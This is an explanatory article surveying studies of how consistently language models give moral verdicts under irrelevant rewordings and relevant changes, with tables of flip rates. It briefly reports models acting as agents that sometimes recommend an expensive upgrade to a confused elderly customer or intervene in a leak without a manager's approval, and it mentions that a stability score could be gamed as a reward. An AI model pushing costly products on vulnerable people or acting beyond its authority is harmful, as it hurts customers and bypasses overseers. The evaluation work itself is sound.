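|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 39.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as the noise floor and conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise. However, this floor isn't directly comparable with the flip rate. The flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of three earlier ones, while the floor counts every dilemma on which those three were not unanimous. If there are only two possible verdicts, noise alone makes a new answer disagree with the majority a third to two-thirds as often as it makes three answers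 disagree among themselves. A comparable floor would therefore be roughly 3% to 6%, so surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. The effect of point of view is far above either floor.

The choice of floor also affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek V3 flipped ten points more often than GPT-4.1 when the point of view changed. Subtracting the published floors leaves both models with an excess of 13 to 14 points, but subtracting a third of each floor leaves DeepSeek V3 with a much larger excess than GPT-4.1.

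#### Whether the point-of-view edits are irrelevant

The paper counts two edits as changes in point of view. The first retells the story in the third person, calling the poster "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The second flipped 21.3%, but it keeps the first person and mainly removes the forum's vocabulary, so "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole?") becomes "Am I at fault?". This hardly changes the point of view, and it may change the question, since a person can be at fault without being an asshole. The paper also describes evaluation prompts tailored to each format, so the answer options may have changed too.

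The third-person version is harder to classify. A reader might reasonably trust the same claims more from a third-person narrator, who sounds neutral, than from a poster, who is part of the quarrel and has a motive to tell it favourably. But extra trust doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it should lead to more verdicts against the other party, and the models gave fewer. They also blamed the poster less often, and more often blamed everyone or no one.

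Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and agreed that the central conflict had survived in all of them. But Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of narrator can alter the apparent agency, intentions and social distance of the people involved. Without human verdicts on the rewritten stories, we don't know whether people's verdicts would have changed too. A builder should treat the 24.3% as an upper estimate of false flips from point of view, and mark this kind of retelling "undecided" until somebody collects human verdicts.

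Another group of edits in the same study added possible evidence. Adding an admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" flipped 12.1% of verdicts, slightly more than half as many as removing the forum's vocabulary did. An admission can be relevant without being decisive, so many of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. Still, one would hope that adding an admission would flip more verdicts than removing the vocabulary.

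#### Changing how the question is asked

The case for calling the protocol flips false is much stronger, because neither the story nor the question changed. For GPT-4.1, moving the same instructions from one part of the prompt to another changed 39% of verdicts. This test used 100 unedited texts per model. Across the full sample of 1,200 texts, most of them edited, agreement between the structured protocols was only 67.6%.

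The protocol experiment has a larger share of fragile cases than the experiment with edited stories, so these figures don't show that protocol matters three times as much as surface edits. Its 1,200 texts contain equal numbers from four categories of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable.

The models behaved differently again when they received only the dilemma and could answer freely. Another model sorted their replies into the same categories. The share blaming the poster fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, while 21% gave no verdict. Such replies are hard to sort, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66% of them. But the drop is large enough that a builder shouldn't assume a forced-choice test predicts the advice a user will get in conversation.

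#### Irrelevant stories before the case

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (February 2026) tested how a short, unrelated story placed before a moral question affects models' responses. The stories described mildly pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a bad smell. The researchers read each model's probabilities directly, so random variation between answers is not a concern. For choices between two actions, they also averaged over both orders of the options.

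A builder who tests distractors needs a neutral version as a control, because adding even a neutral story can change a model's verdicts. With unpleasant stories, Llama-3.2-3B became about 30 percentage points less likely than with no story to choose the clearly moral action in easy cases, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Across all the models, unpleasant stories lowered that probability by at most nine points compared with neutral ones, so at least 20 of Llama's 30 points must come from adding any story at all. For Gemma-3-4B, the emotional content did make the difference on a set of everyday situations. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that it judged an act wrong by 48 points compared with no story and 53 points compared with a neutral one.

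Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. In one written chain of reasoning, Qwen3-4B considered whether a dirty flat had put the user in a bad mood, and what such a person would be likely to do. It seems to have been predicting behaviour instead of judging it, which is another way a framing effect can result from the model answering a different question.

Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested with these stories have only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller for the fourth, GPT-4.1. Results from July 2026 on much stronger models are more encouraging, although they don't concern verdicts. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues gave 1,000 short moral cases to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to list the morally relevant features (*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating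 Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, 2026). They then added the same distracting stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation.

The lists often changed in length, but their content stayed similar. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, each model's lists for the original and altered cases averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. Unrelated cases are a weak baseline, and comparing two sets of answers to the same unaltered case would give a stricter one.

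Like the people in Andow's disease experiment, these models could recognise much the same considerations under each framing and still change their verdicts. Stable lists also don't show whether a model has missed a flip because, as Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that produced the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable.

### Evidence on missed flips

The clearest demonstration of missed flips dates from August 2025. Schröder and colleagues took 30 short descriptions of good or bad acts from earlier studies and altered a few words in each so that the meaning changed. They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original or the altered items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both sets. These are some of the average ratings:

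| Change in the description | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
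| Setting traps to kill stray cats → to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across the 30 items, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, so the model would have scored well above the people on consistency.

Testing only the original items would also have been misleading. On those items, the correlation between human and model ratings was at least 0.97 for all four models (1 would be a perfect match), but on the altered items it fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. A model's agreement with people on familiar descriptions is therefore weak evidence that it will respond to changes in them.

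One of the four models, Centaur, is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its ratings moved by an average of 1.25 points, compared with 1.18 for the original Llama, so training on many human answers did not teach the model to respond to these changes. However, those answers were not pairs of nearly identical texts with a separate label for each framing, and training on such pairs might work better.

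Some gaps between people and models in this experiment aren't missed flips. Some of the altered items are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and many of the human averages moved close to zero, which could reflect disagreement or confusion as much as a considered verdict. People gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, presumably because many read it as helping him across. The items about prisoners and debts are better evidence, because it's clear why the verdict should change. All four models were fairly old when the study appeared, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current models.

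#### Changes in circumstances

Sauter and Schirmer tested a broader set of 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in November 2025 and first reported the results in March 2026. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Each dilemma had up to three variations that strengthened the case for breaking the rule. One spelled out the good consequences, one added vivid suffering, and one replaced the strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends.

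As in the mixed scheme for labels, the researchers kept the variations separate but averaged over differences they considered irrelevant. Each figure combines 60 answers from three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, so these models evidently don't ignore context. But they didn't respond to it as people did. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the share choosing to break the rule rose by 12 points for family and friends, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for explicit consequences. Explicit consequences had the largest effect on most of the models.

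Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas were not always better at predicting how people's verdicts would change. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict on 65% of the original dilemmas, and an older model, OpenHermes-2.5, matched it on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes was better at predicting *which* dilemmas people would judge differently when consequences or suffering were added. Its rank correlations were 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. These comparisons between models are weak because, with only 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation must be about 0.45 to be confidently distinguished from zero. None of Claude Sonnet 4.5's three correlations reached that level.

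The three variations may not all belong in the relevant set. Being someone's parent can be a reason to act, and so can a consequence that the original left out. But mentioning "terrified screams" may not add a reason, because any reader already knows that hostages are frightened. A builder who decides that vivid description should not count would treat the models' response to it as a false flip, even though people respond the same way. Sauter and Schirmer call it an open question how sensitive a model should be.

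They also acknowledge that they had no control with irrelevant changes. Some of the shift might therefore come from adding any sentence at all, as it did for Llama in the experiments with distracting stories. Almost all the large shifts went towards breaking the rule, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. But a model that favours whichever option the latest sentence supports would produce the same pattern. A matched test would include one version with an equally long but irrelevant sentence, and another with an equally long sentence that supports keeping the rule.

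#### Questions with opposite correct answers

A cleaner way to look for verdicts that should change with the framing but don't is to write two questions about one scenario that have opposite correct answers. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) pairs a question about whether an act is acceptable given a stated rule with one about whether it is acceptable considering its effects on those involved. The correct answer changes with the framing because the framing changes what is being asked.

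Only ten pairs among the dataset's 1,452 examples have opposite correct answers. On these, Qwen2.5-7B answered 40% of the rule questions and 80% of the outcome questions correctly. A model whose answers didn't depend on the framing would give the same answer to both questions in a pair and get exactly one right, scoring 50% overall. Qwen answered 12 of the 20 questions correctly, or 60%, which is barely better. The uncertainty is large with so few questions, and the 95% interval for the 80% score runs from about 48% to 96%.

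Shi also looked for the framing in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A simple classifier used these numbers to tell whether a question was about rules or outcomes, and it made no errors on ordinary test questions. On newly written phrasings, its accuracy fell to 59%, below the 75% from a keyword search. Shi then added to the activations the direction that separates the two framings. This raised the model's score on the ten rule questions from four to seven and left its score on the outcome questions at eight. The model apparently encoded the difference between the questions but didn't use it properly.

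### Both errors in one experiment

Few studies test irrelevant and relevant changes on the same cases. The closest is a study that Libert and colleagues published in September 2026, which tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model acted as an automated agent in three scenarios. In one, it could recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In another, it had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. In the third, it could tell a bank's prospective customer about data policies or only give a link. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes, and collected 100 answers to every version.

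Paraphrasing alone could almost completely reverse a model's behaviour. The largest difference between two paraphrases at the same level was 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. Even Mistral Large, the most stable model on this measure, had a difference of 46 points. These are each model's worst results across 15 combinations of scenario and level, so they show how large a false flip can be but not how often one occurs.

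The models did better when the stakes changed. As the price of the upgrade rose from a small fee to half the customer's monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending it 96% of the time to 2%. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their recommendations, which looks like a missed flip. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price.

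Libert and colleagues measure how models respond to rising stakes using monotonicity, which only penalises reversals like GPT-5.4's, so a model that never changes its answer gets the maximum score. At every level of harm from the chemical leak, several models followed an engineer's request to intervene, and they scored close to the maximum overall. Their consistency is appropriate if intervening is right even for a minor leak, but monotonicity doesn't test whether it is.

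Another part of the experiment does detect missed flips. The researchers added information that settled each dilemma, so that everyone affected preferred the same option and everyone in authority permitted it. In the original data-policy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always disclosed the details, but it chose correctly in only about 72% of the settled versions. Sometimes it still chose to disclose the details after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 gave unstable answers to the original dilemma but was right every time in the settled versions.

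For that scenario, a builder measuring only stability would have preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one measuring only the response to new information would have chosen GPT-5.4. Neither result carries over reliably to other scenarios or newer models, so builders have to repeat the test for each use. Libert and colleagues also advise against using their combined score as a training reward, because the easiest way to raise it may be to hold one firm preference whatever the circumstances.
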